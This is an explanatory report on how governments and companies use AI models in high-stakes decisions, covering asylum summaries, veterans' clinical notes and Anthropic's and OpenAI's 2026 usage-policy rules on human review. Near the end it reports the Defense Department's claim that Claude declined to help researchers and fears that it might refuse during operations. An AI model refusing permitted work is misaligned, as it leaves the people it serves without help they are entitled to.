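Mahmood told Parliament that she no longer had confidence in Guildford, and he retired within days. The inspectorate and a parliamentary inquiry examined the decision, and the Home Affairs Committee noted that the force had also asked the UK Football Policing Unit for a peer review. Few decisions receive that much scrutiny, and here it came too late for the supporters who had wanted to see the match.

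### Summaries of asylum interviews

UK Home Office caseworkers now use two AI tools when deciding asylum claims. One summarises the transcript of the applicant's interview, and the other searches the department's policy documents to answer questions about conditions in the applicant's country. The search tool was available to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summary tool from April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group on 12 October 2026.

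Open Rights Group says both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the Home Office accesses through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Despite the title, caseworkers are not pasting interviews into the public version of ChatGPT. If the group is right about the model, the department rolled out the summary tool across asylum casework in 2026 with a model that OpenAI had released in 2024.

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a man tells his interviewer that soldiers arrested him twice, and the summary mentions only the second arrest. A caseworker who later finds the first arrest in another document may conclude that he has changed his story. She could check the transcript, but the summarization tool is there partly so that she doesn't have to read it.

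The Home Office knew from its own pilot that this was a realistic danger. In an evaluation published in April 2025, it reported that 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete and that it had removed them from the pilot. Twenty-three percent of caseworkers were not fully confident in the summaries. Open Rights Group reports that spot checks since then have found a higher error rate than the pilot did.

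According to the group, Home Office experts checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries generated between April and July 2026. If the error rate were still 9 percent, about 90 of every 1,000 summaries would be faulty, but the experts would check only three of the 1,000 and would most likely find no errors in those three.

The figure counts only checks by the department's subject experts. Caseworkers may have compared many of the other 99.7 percent of summaries with the transcripts themselves, but no published figure shows how often they do this. A small sample can be adequate for estimating an error rate if it contains enough cases, but checking it doesn't protect an applicant whose summary falls outside it.

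Open Rights Group also claims that there is no quality assurance for the summaries, but its own figures on expert checks and spot checks suggest that there is some, though very little. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, and it chose which findings to stress. But its evidence comes largely from the government: ministers' answers to eleven parliamentary questions, two ministerial letters and six responses to freedom-of-information requests.

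The Home Office says the tools assist caseworkers, who still make the decisions. It refused to disclose the prompts that control the summaries, or key information about staff training and how it tests the tools. The group also found some of its answers contradictory. The department has no plans for an independent audit.

The department's position is good if caseworkers check the summaries. But then the department should be able to show how often caseworkers correct them, and the summaries save much less time if caseworkers have to read the whole transcript.

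The Home Office doesn't tell applicants when AI has summarised their case, so they can't check the summary themselves. A legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned in March 2026 concluded that the department was probably acting unlawfully, partly because people may have a right to correct inaccurate personal data. No court has ruled on the question.

The group also hasn't identified an applicant who lost a case because of a bad summary. It documents a known source of error and very little expert checking. Applicants don't know that the summaries exist, so the absence of a proven victim is only weak evidence that the tools are safe.

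### Clinical notes at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a health service for veterans, gives staff two general-purpose chatbots that they may use with patient information, its own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A doctor can enter the details of a visit, ask for a clinical note and copy the result into the patient's record.

The department's internal watchdog, the VA Office of Inspector General, issued a preliminary memorandum on 15 January 2026, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It warned that the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides the department's care, had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The inspectors published their full findings on 11 June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

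Unlike the grants, this case had no single decision to examine. A note drafted by a chatbot in March may influence a prescription that a different doctor writes in August without knowing the note's origin. The first doctor may have deferred to the model, and the second then relies on what looks like a colleague's record.

Nobody knows how often this happens, because the department cannot measure how much clinicians use the chatbots for patient care. The inspectors did find an internal app where staff shared prompts. Of the 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarising patient care. The prompts show what some employees wanted from the tools, but not how many patients were involved.

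The department left individual users to check the output. Its AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines, an analogy that the VA Office of Inspector General called flawed. A search engine leads a doctor to a source she can read, but a chatbot gives her a new text, and she can't tell from that text alone whether it has left something out.

The department was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes. It classified the scribe as "high-impact", a federal category for AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as health and safety. That classification triggered safeguards including testing before use, continuing monitoring and additional human oversight. The department did not classify the chatbots as high-impact, although most of the clinical prompts had a similar purpose to the scribe's.

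One explanation is that the scribe has an obvious medical purpose, while a general chatbot can write both clinical notes and text unrelated to medicine. A rule that classifies AI by its intended use can easily miss the chatbot. But the choice was also deliberate. One of the department's AI leaders told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The White House memorandum behind that view told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI, but also to manage risks in proportion to the danger.

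To illustrate possible errors, the inspectors cited a study by Asgari and colleagues of AI-written clinical documentation. The models hallucinated at a rate of 1.5 percent and left out relevant information at a rate of 3.5 percent. The researchers considered 44 percent of the hallucinations major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, and 17 percent of the omissions major. The rate was therefore about 0.7 percent for major hallucinations and 0.6 percent for major omissions. The study did not measure the department's own chatbots, whose error rates could be higher or lower.

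The inspectors then searched the department's patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. But the system had no category for AI, and the department had no way to identify notes that AI had helped to write. If a false entry in a note led to the wrong dose, a patient-safety manager might record only the outcome, without mentioning the chatbot or even knowing it was involved.

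Task & Purpose, a military news outlet, pointed out that the January memorandum cited no specific cases in which patient safety was at risk. The June report also documented no patient injuries. The evidence supports the inspectors' claim that the department could not detect harm to patients, but it does not show that any occurred.

The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other documents for their review. They then compared the output with the original material and took responsibility for the final text. This full verification suggests that an institution can use these tools responsibly, though it is harder for a clinician to check output this way between two appointments.

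The department's health chief accepted two of the VA Office of Inspector General's three recommendations outright. He accepted in principle the third, which was to define permissible clinical uses. He promised guidance that would require performance assessments before deployment, ongoing monitoring and penalties for inappropriate use. The department also brought patient-safety staff into its AI governance and started work on a way to report AI-related incidents. The target date for all three recommendations is April 2027, fifteen months after the first warning.

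### Invented citations

The best-documented form of unchecked output is the citation of a source that doesn't exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court cases worldwide involving material that AI invented. It listed 509 cases by November 2025 and has certainly grown since, but it includes only those that a court noticed and wrote about. These errors are unusually easy to prove, because a judge or opposing lawyer can look up the cited case. A real case that a model has misdescribed is harder to catch. Official reports have the same problem, but fewer opponents read them. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report to the Australian government on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. The report contained non-existent references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, which came to light after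 an academic read it closely. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o and maintained that its findings and recommendations had not changed.

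## What do the developers' usage policies require?

Anyone who uses Claude to assess a benefits claim or ChatGPT to summarise an asylum interview has to follow the developer's usage policy. Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote theirs in autumn 2026. Both require a person to review high-stakes output before it takes effect, but neither explicitly requires the reviewer to check it against evidence from outside the model.

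Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026, five weeks after the company published it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are effective from 20 November. Anthropic's rules are far more detailed, so most of the difficult cases depend on its definitions.

### What counts as high-risk for Anthropic

Anthropic regulates what it calls a "High-risk AI Recommendation". Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, this means using Claude to provide a recommendation in any of eleven areas:

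| Area | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advice on someone's rights, liability or legal dispute; documents for them to sign or file |
| Medical | Diagnosis, treatment, medication and dose; interpreting someone's symptoms or test results |
| Finance | Personal advice on specific investments; advice on someone's taxes; tax returns |
| Credit | Granting, refusing, pricing, reducing or closing credit; credit scores used for this |
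| Insurance | Underwriting, pricing, claims, coverage and cancellation |
| Housing | Rental and purchase applications, ending a tenancy, eviction, foreclosure |
| Employment | Screening and ranking applicants, hiring, promotion, shifts, pay, evaluation, dismissal |
| Education and credentials | Admissions, decisive exams other than multiple choice, professional licences, misconduct |
| Healthcare access | Triage and waiting-list priority; eligibility for treatment or care |
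| Public benefits and services | Eligibility, amount, suspension and termination |
| Legal status and adjudication | Outcomes of civil, administrative and arbitration cases; immigration, asylum and citizenship |

The legal, medical and finance entries mostly concern advice someone receives, while the rest concern decisions an organisation makes about someone. Anthropic doesn't define "recommendation", although its meaning matters a good deal.

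Some entries cover more than their titles suggest. For example, a warehouse that lets Claude set its workers' shifts needs a qualified person to review the schedule. Other entries are narrower, such as finance, which covers advice to buy a particular fund but apparently not advice to pay off credit-card debt before saving for retirement, even though the debt advice matters more to most households.

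The table omits criminal justice because Anthropic bans using Claude to make or suggest decisions to arrest, charge or sentence someone, however carefully a human reviews them. But an immigration authority that follows the rules on review and disclosure may use Claude to recommend refusing asylum. Anthropic may also agree to different terms with some government customers.

The policy binds app users, companies that build products on Claude and those companies' own customers. A business could therefore be exposed to what users do with its customer-facing chatbot, according to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary on the new text by the law firm Marks & Clerk.

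### Review and disclosure

A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before someone receives it as advice or an organisation uses it to implement a decision. Reviewers are qualified if they have the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one for the activity. They must also have the authority to change the recommendation.

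Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) required review by a "qualified professional" but did not mention authority or describe how thorough the review had to be. It made "your business" responsible for the accuracy of the information, whereas the current policy makes the qualified person responsible for the accuracy of what is delivered or decided.

With that last change, the policy now names an employee who signs off three hundred recommendations a day as answerable for each one, even though she probably didn't choose the model or the workload. The customer still has to put the controls in place, and a company that breaks the rules can still lose access to Claude.

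Anthropic also requires organisations to tell people clearly if advice they receive, or a decision about them, is based on a high-risk recommendation that AI produced. Organisations don't have to name Claude, reveal what the model recommended or what information it used, or explain how to contest the result. Anthropic sets no deadline for the disclosure. A benefits agency could apparently comply with one clear sentence in the refusal letter.

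Even that sentence would have given the humanities scholars who lost their grants, or asylum applicants in the UK, a reason to ask how AI had affected their cases.

A separate rule requires operators of chatbots and agents that talk to the public to tell users they are dealing with AI, whatever the subject. Operators must do this at the start of each session or in the product's interface.

### What Anthropic leaves out

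Anthropic exempts several uses from the review and disclosure requirements in its high-risk rules. One is general information, such as explaining how a treatment works without applying it to a particular patient. Wellness tips on sleep or exercise are also exempt, as is helping someone understand a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given them, as long as Claude doesn't add its own recommendation.

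Organisations may also use Claude for internal drafting, research, summaries and analysis if the result is not the final recommendation. They may use it to carry out a decision a person has already made, or to apply a fixed rule or formula where "the model exercises no judgment about the individual".

The fixed-rule exclusion can cause problems when applying the rule takes judgement. For example, a disability claimant's earnings went over the limit in two months, but one of his payments was back pay. Comparing a payslip with the limit takes no judgement, but deciding which month the back pay belonged to does. An agency could honestly describe its system as applying a fixed rule and still leave that decisive question to the model. Anthropic's wording should bring this case under the policy's requirements, because Claude exercised judgement, but only if the agency notices that it did.

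Anthropic waives review, where the law permits, for some decisions that are "wholly favorable" to the person concerned. There are four kinds:

- paying an insurance claim
- approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered
- granting eligibility for a healthcare service or programme
- granting or continuing a public benefit or service

A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions doesn't qualify.

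A wrong refusal can leave a sick person without treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer or agency money, and review takes time that an applicant may not have. Anthropic didn't extend the waiver to jobs, university places or tenancies, perhaps because accepting one applicant usually means rejecting another. It also left out loans, perhaps because a loan can harm a borrower who can't repay it.

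The waiver is less safe for public benefits than it seems, because agencies often reclaim money they paid by mistake. If a model wrongly approves a claimant in March, a decision that was wholly favourable at the time may lead to a demand for repayment in November.

It's also unclear whether the organisation must still disclose its use of AI. Anthropic mentions only human review in the waiver, which suggests that its own disclosure rule still applies. But it adds that "additional legal obligations such as disclosure may still apply", which could mean that disclosure is now only a legal matter.

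### From banned decisions to reviewed ones

Anthropic started with a stricter-sounding rule. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited businesses from making automated decisions about people's creditworthiness, employment or housing. Businesses could use Claude to help give consumers legal, medical or financial advice if a qualified professional reviewed the advice and the businesses disclosed the use of AI.

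In June 2024 Anthropic put these subjects into one list of high-risk uses and allowed all of them with professional review. *Updating our Usage Policy*, which announced the change, explained that some decisions have significant consequences for individuals and require specialised expertise. The change may have loosened the policy less than it appears to, since a decision that a professional has really reviewed was arguably never "automated".

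The 2024 rules covered content for the public and "decisions made about an individual". Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) states that the requirements apply to consumer-facing output and not to business-to-business interactions. The updated policy was in force from September 2025 until November 2026.

The difference matters a great deal for people who never see the model. When a benefits official reads Claude's answer and sends the claimant a letter, only the official sees the output. Under the earlier wording, the agency could have argued that this use was not consumer-facing. The disclosure clause from that period, which survives in *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), a page by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, supports this reading. It required organisations to disclose their use of AI if they presented the output "directly to individuals or consumers". Under the 2026 text,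 a decision about the claimant is enough for the requirements to apply, whoever reads the output.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026), by the German trade journalist Cornelißen, likewise reports that, according to Anthropic, the duties stay the same and only their scope is now precise. That could be true if Anthropic always meant "consumer-facing" to include decisions about consumers. But on the plain meaning of Anthropic's 2025 post, the new policy protects people whom the old one left out and largely restores the reach of the 2024 rules.

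Cornelißen also pointed out that, either way, a product team's customers and lawyers can hold the team to a duty once it is explicit in the text.

Anthropic loosened its requirements for one category. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the seven high-risk categories in 2025 included content that organisations generate and publish automatically. Such content needed human review and an AI label. The 2026 list omits this category, so the high-risk rules now allow a website to publish automatically written articles about drug side effects without review, provided they remain general. Anthropic's separate ban on spreading false health information still applies.

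### OpenAI's shorter rule

OpenAI addresses the subject in one clause of a long list of prohibited uses, which bans "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". High-stakes actions include decisions and steps such as making a transaction or submitting a form, if they materially affect someone's safety, rights, access to essential services or "other consequential interests".

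OpenAI then names twelve areas, nine of which overlap at least partly with Anthropic's: education, housing, employment, finance and credit, insurance, legal, medical, essential government services and migration. The other three are critical infrastructure, safety components of products, and national security, intelligence and law enforcement, where OpenAI also requires its own prior approval.

OpenAI's list is open-ended because "such as" introduces it, while Anthropic's is closed. A cancelled humanities grant, for example, falls under Anthropic's rules only if a research grant counts as government "assistance" to an individual. OpenAI's wording about "other consequential interests" could more easily cover it.

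The previous version, OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025), banned automating high-stakes "decisions" in nearly the same areas but didn't explain what made a decision high-stakes. The new version replaces "decisions" with "actions" and adds a test, which is whether the action has a material effect on a person.

The change of noun matters mostly for agents. A tenant might tell an agent to deal with an eviction notice, and the agent might file a defence that admits the arrears. Another agent might submit a visa application with the wrong travel history. Most people wouldn't call either of these a decision, but both could do serious harm. OpenAI had already restricted some uses of its agent. *Using Operator in line with our policies* tells users not to make automated decisions in sensitive domains without human involvement and not to automate investment transactions. The general policy now covers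 consequential steps of any kind.

The clause doesn't specify when the review has to happen. The tenant approved the task at the start but didn't see the filing. If her first instruction counted as human review, the clause would hardly restrict agents, so OpenAI presumably means that someone must look at the filing before it goes to the court. The clause also doesn't specify whether one approval can cover a batch of two hundred submissions.

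A separate OpenAI rule bars anyone from building or offering AI tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless there is "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". It also bars anyone from stating or implying that the AI itself holds professional credentials.

In autumn 2025, the earlier wording led to viral posts claiming that ChatGPT would no longer answer health and legal questions. OpenAI executives replied that the model's behaviour hadn't changed and that it could still provide general medical and legal information, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite*. The rule at the time prohibited the "provision" of such advice, which a reader could take to include ChatGPT's own answers. OpenAI has since aimed the clause at people who build or offer tools for others, which removes most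 of that doubt.

Whether a service requires a licence still depends on where the user lives. Illinois, for example, prohibits therapy through AI unless a licensed professional delivers the service, and Nevada and Utah also restrict it, according to *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Donelson. A developer who offers the same counselling app in all fifty states may therefore break OpenAI's rule in some but not others. OpenAI also doesn't define "appropriate involvement", which could mean that a therapist reads every reply or that she approved the app's script once.

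The main terms compare as follows:

| Policy | Areas | Review | Disclosure to the affected person | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from 12 November 2026 | Eleven, closed list; criminal justice decisions banned | Meaningful review by a qualified person who can change the output | Required, without naming the model | General information, internal drafts and summaries, fixed rules; no review for four kinds of wholly favourable decision |
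| OpenAI, from 20 November 2026 | Twelve, open list | "Human review", not defined; a licensed professional for tools giving licensed advice | No general duty | Exceptions that OpenAI approves case by case; none for favourable decisions |

### An insurer refuses a claim

Suppose a woman files an insurance claim for water damage to her kitchen. Her insurer's system, built on Claude, reads her policy and the plumber's report. It recommends refusing the claim because the pipe had leaked slowly for months, which the policy excludes. An employee approves the recommendation ten seconds later, and the insurer sends the refusal.

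Determining the outcome of a claim is on Anthropic's list. The fixed-rule exclusion doesn't apply, because Claude had to judge from the plumber's description whether the leak was slow or sudden. The refusal is unfavourable to the claimant, so a qualified person must review it. An experienced claims handler would probably qualify, though she would also need a licence where the law requires one. She must also be able to overturn the recommendation, which she can do if the system has a "reject" button and her manager lets her use it.

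The employee can't have read the plumber's report in ten seconds, so she can't have formed her own view of the leak, and it would be hard to call her review meaningful. But Anthropic sets no minimum time, and ten seconds might be enough if the woman's policy had expired two years before the leak. The duration is evidence of a breach, but whether there was one depends on what the employee needed to look at.

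The insurer must also tell the woman that AI produced the recommendation. If it sends the standard refusal letter without mentioning this, it breaks the policy, even if the employee spent an hour on the file. Disclosure is much easier to check than the quality of the review, because a checker only has to read the letter.

The insurer has a stronger defence if it uses an OpenAI model. It needs human review because insurance is on the list and a refusal clearly affects the woman's interests, but it can say that a human reviewed the decision. OpenAI could sensibly answer that clicking a button isn't review, though its policy has no equivalent of "meaningfully", "qualified" or "authority" to support that reading. The policy also doesn't require the insurer to tell the woman about the model.

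OpenAI's policy becomes the stricter one if the model recommends paying the claim in full. Anthropic lets the insurer pay without human involvement. OpenAI makes no exception for decisions in the claimant's favor, so on a literal reading someone still has to review the payment. If the model recommends paying 80 percent, both companies require review.

Anthropic's waiver could also change which claims the employee sees. If the system pays the easy claims automatically, only the doubtful ones reach her, each with a recommendation to refuse it or pay less. She may come to see refusal as normal. This is a guess, but an insurer that adopts the waiver would be wise to test it.

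### People who ask about themselves

Suppose a man asks Claude whether he can halve his blood-pressure tablets because they make him dizzy. Anthropic's policy includes dose adjustment in its list of medical uses. Read literally, it requires a qualified person to review Claude's answer before the man receives it. But he is using Claude directly, with no one to review the answer, and he can't show it to a pharmacist without receiving it first.

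The more plausible reading is that the rules apply to people who use Claude to advise or decide about somebody else. Anthropic writes about preparing documents "for them to sign or file" and wants the affected person to know that AI was involved. Telling them would be pointless if they had typed the question themselves. On this reading, no one has to review the answer when people ask Claude about their own situation.

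Anthropic never states this limit, though. None of its exclusions mentions people who ask on their own behalf, and the one for general information doesn't fit, because Claude would be applying its knowledge to his tablets and his dizziness. If his daughter asks on his behalf and passes on the answer, she is using Claude to advise another individual, who might rely on it, so the policy seems to require her to find a pharmacist. Anthropic can hardly have intended that, but the policy has no exception for families.

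Suppose the man asks the same question through a pharmacy chain's chatbot, which also runs on Claude. Because the pharmacy is advising a customer, a qualified person must review the answer before he sees it. The pharmacy will have to have a pharmacist review the chatbot's answers or restrict it to general information. The question, the model and the risk to the man are the same in both cases, but only the pharmacy is required to provide a professional check.

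OpenAI's text leads to the same conclusion more clearly. The man isn't building or offering a tool for others, so the licensed-advice rule doesn't apply to him. The ban on automated actions doesn't either, because he reads the answer before he touches the tablets and is, in effect, his own human reviewer. OpenAI does offer a tool that answers such questions, but a usage policy sets rules for customers and doesn't bind the company that wrote it.

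Developers have decent reasons to leave private users alone. Adults may make decisions about their own bodies and money, and they have long consulted leaflets, relatives and search engines. Requiring a doctor to review every medical answer first would make chatbots useless to people who can't get an appointment, which is often why they ask. OpenAI states in its policy that people should be able to make decisions about their lives and their communities.

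The principle is weaker in this case than it sounds. A person who follows an answer he can't judge is hardly making the decision himself. The benefits official can check an answer against her training, her colleagues and the regulation, but the man has only a packet of tablets and a phone. Human review therefore protects people less when they are alone with the model than when an organisation already stands between them and it.

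Anthropic's 2023 policy had one line for someone like him, which asked users to "independently verify" Claude's responses. The policy included no mechanism to make this happen, and he may never have read it. The line was gone from the usage policy by June 2024. Today Anthropic asks users to report output they believe is inaccurate, which is not verification and helps only once they have noticed a problem.

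### A summary that settles the case

Anthropic's exclusion for internal summaries and analysis applies if the result isn't the "ultimate" recommendation. Much office work needs an exclusion like this. A lawyer who has Claude summarise forty letters before she writes her own advice shouldn't need a second lawyer to review the summary.

The exclusion becomes a problem when nobody reads the original. Suppose that a tool like the UK Home Office's, but built on Claude, leaves out one of an asylum applicant's two arrests and makes no recommendation. The caseworker reads only the summary, finds that the account lacks detail and refuses the claim, possibly because of the omission. She made the decision herself, so on a literal reading the tool made no high-risk recommendation, and the authority owed the applicant neither a review of the summary nor disclosure.

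A lawyer for the applicant could argue that the exclusion covers only work that does "not actually provide" a recommendation, and that a summary does provide one if it determines the outcome in practice. The argument gets stronger the more evaluation the summary contains. A line such as "the applicant's account is inconsistent on the number of arrests" comes close to recommending refusal. A summary that only leaves something out is a harder case and probably more dangerous, because the caseworker has nothing to disagree with.

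Anthropic's list of high-risk uses is uneven in how it treats work that informs a decision. Assessing creditworthiness counts as high-risk if a lender uses the assessment for its decision. So does ranking job candidates, even if a manager makes the choice, and interpreting medical test results for a diagnosis. For asylum and public benefits, the list mentions only deciding, recommending or determining the outcome. An immigration office that asks Claude to summarize an applicant's persecution therefore may not have the duties that a bank clearly has when it asks Claude to assess an applicant's finances.

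OpenAI's policy lists migration, and the summary could count as one of the "other steps" that materially affect a person. If it does, it is unclear what the human has to review. The caseworker read the summary, so in one sense she reviewed the model's output. But the policy doesn't require her to open the transcript, which is the only way she would have found the missing arrest.

Anthropic could close much of this gap by extending the credit wording to the other areas, so that any assessment or summary an organisation uses for a high-risk decision would need review. That review would take up much of the time that the summaries save.

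### A review in name only

Neither company gives a test for whether a review is sufficient. Anthropic's four conditions (meaningful review, qualification, authority and responsibility) are the more serious attempt and would rule out some sham arrangements. Under them, the two DOGE staff who cancelled the humanities grants would have struggled to meet the qualification condition, because neither had any experience in awarding grants.

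The condition on authority is harder to apply. The agency's acting chairman had the legal power to stop the cancellations, but DOGE staff overruled his objections. It is unclear from Anthropic's text whether formal authority is enough. It is also unclear whether a claims handler has enough authority if she can approve a recommendation with one click but must write a page of justification each time she rejects one.

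Much depends on how "meaningfully" is read, and it can be read leniently. A reviewer could read all of Claude's reasoning, find it coherent and approve it, and she would have spent time, understood the argument and used her training. But if Claude misread the plumber's report, its reasoning will be coherent and wrong, and she'll find out only by opening the report. Anthropic requires her to be able to "evaluate the output", which may imply looking at the evidence, but it never states that she must look at the evidence or that the organisation must give her access to it.

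Anthropic had reason not to set a minimum review time, since its policy covers both exam marking and evictions, and a good pharmacist can spot a tenfold overdose at a glance. But it could have required, for example, that reviewers have access to the source documents, have a workload that leaves time to open them, or record what they checked. The policy requires none of these. If an insurer's employees approve 99.8 percent of Claude's recommendations, the model may be excellent or the review may be meaningless, and Anthropic doesn't require the insurer to keep the records that would show which.

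## Who enforces these rules, and who is exempt?

A usage policy is part of a contract, so the developer has to enforce it, but it can act only on breaches it notices. A skipped human review is among the hardest breaches to notice.

### What a developer can see

When the insurer in the water-damage example uses Claude, the plumber's report goes to a server and a recommendation to refuse the claim comes back. Anthropic may be able to read both, subject to its privacy terms. But the employee clicks "approve" in the insurer's own software, and the refusal letter goes out from there. Anthropic usually can't see whether she opened the plumber's report, or even whether the insurer refused the claim.

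Monitoring can show a developer which customers use its model for high-stakes decisions, but rarely which of them skip the required review by a qualified person. If an insurer asks Claude whether to refuse a claim, the conversation looks the same whether or not anyone reviews the answer. Many other breaches are visible in the conversation itself, such as a request for ransomware, which software that scans requests can catch.

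Agents may be a partial exception. If an agent recommends a refusal and then emails the refusal letter, the developer might see both steps in one log with no human message between them. But the customer may still have an approval step that the log doesn't show.

The penalties are similar at both companies. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use and may warn customers, slow or limit their access, suspend them or cut them off. OpenAI also monitors use and can withdraw access or impose unspecified "other penalties", which customers can appeal. Neither usage policy mentions inspecting a customer's records, which is where evidence of a skipped review would be. Neither commits the company to publishing its enforcement decisions, so outsiders have no way under the policies to find out how often customers are penalised for skipping a review.

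OpenAI offers a way to report misuse, but the woman with the flooded kitchen can hardly report a missing review if she doesn't know that a model was involved. Suspending the insurer would end its access to the model, but her claim would still be refused.

A developer could also ask customers about their plans before they start. According to the changelog of its usage policies, OpenAI ran an "App Review" process and required customers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to monitoring. A reviewer can ask in advance who will check the output and how long they'll have, which scanning conversations can't establish. But asking every customer takes staff, and a customer could promise a review and then drop it. OpenAI now requires prior approval mainly for services that give others direct access to its models and for customers in national security, intelligence and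 law enforcement.

### Exceptions for governments

OpenAI can exempt partners from some of its rules. It decides case by case, considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. An exception may require written terms and applies only to the approved partner and use, under the approved conditions. OpenAI doesn't specify which restrictions it may lift, or promise to publish the exceptions it grants. Someone affected by a decision therefore can't tell from the public policy which rules apply to the organisation making it.

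Principles that OpenAI published in July 2026 require human judgement in national security and law enforcement, even for customers it has approved. They also cover its existing work with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026).

The principles address deference much more directly than the general usage policy. OpenAI writes that human judgement must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". It warns that reviewers may defer to a system's output, lack the time to assess it or be unable to understand it. It will therefore consider whether a system allows real judgement at the moment of decision, as well as whether a human is nominally involved. It also rules out specific uses, such as letting a system automatically determine that someone meets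 the legal standard for arrest, detention or surveillance.

OpenAI's usage policy requires only "human review" from insurers and hospitals and doesn't define the term, though OpenAI evidently knows how a review can become a formality.

The principles are more permissive about the use of force than that language suggests. OpenAI requires people to make informed decisions about the conditions for using a system, including the type of target, the area and the duration, but not about every action the system takes. For example, an officer might authorise a system to engage enemy drones over one stretch of coast for six hours without asking her about each drone. She may have no time to approve every interception, which is a serious argument for the rule. But she may then never look at the evidence about a particular target. OpenAI doesn't categorically disallow systems that help select targets,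 though it promises them "heightened scrutiny".

All this depends on people who can exercise such judgement. Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026) reports that Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told a conference in April 2026 that a generation of analysts, service members and diplomats would need to be educated to keep applying it. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* adds that a system can act quickly on outdated context or mistaken assumptions, which makes its errors harder for people to detect before they spread.

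OpenAI also accepts that it may see little of what happens in highly sensitive settings. It wants government officials with the authority and expertise to oversee such use, supported by audit logs and other technical checks where the risk warrants them. It expects its decisions on individual projects to form a kind of "case law", but commits only to sharing those precedents within the company, as far as legal and security obligations allow. The public would learn of them mainly if they led OpenAI to change the principles.

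Anthropic leaves itself more room to make exceptions than OpenAI, which states publicly that human judgement has to remain. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to certain government customers' public mission and legal powers if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately reduce the potential harms. Its usage policy sets no minimum restrictions for these contracts, so on paper it could waive the review requirement for an immigration authority, or even its ban on suggesting whom to arrest.

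### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense

A developer can only offer such terms, and the customer may refuse them. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract that made Claude the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to a timeline by ConductAtlas (2026). The Pentagon then wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Only the objection to autonomous weapons is directly about how much human judgement a decision needs.

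Negotiations broke down in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and issued the formal determination on 3 March. The designation lets the Defense Department exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts and from contractors' work on those contracts.

The Department of War's main argument was that it couldn't depend on Claude. It said that Claude had declined to help researchers at one agency with some questions, and that Anthropic had called a potential operation a breach of its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if Claude refused to help during active operations, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The evidence of refusals may be weaker than it sounds, because Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation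 Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems.

Anthropic doubted that the contracts the department had offered would uphold its two limits, according to a summary by OpenAI, a competitor. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic challenged the designation as unlawful retaliation and has since argued that the outcome exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

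The department had used two statutes, and courts reached opposite results on them. In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on the first, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" compromises a national security system, and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out. In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second by two votes to one. That statute covers risks from "any person", so the majority didn't require hostile intent, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

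Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The second designation stays in force until a court or the department changes it.

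The D.C. Circuit decided that the department could treat a supplier's restrictions on its model as a supply chain risk, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The case was not about whether autonomous weapons need more human control. A developer can still ask for more human judgement than the law requires, but under this ruling it may lose the department's business and the defence work of the department's contractors.

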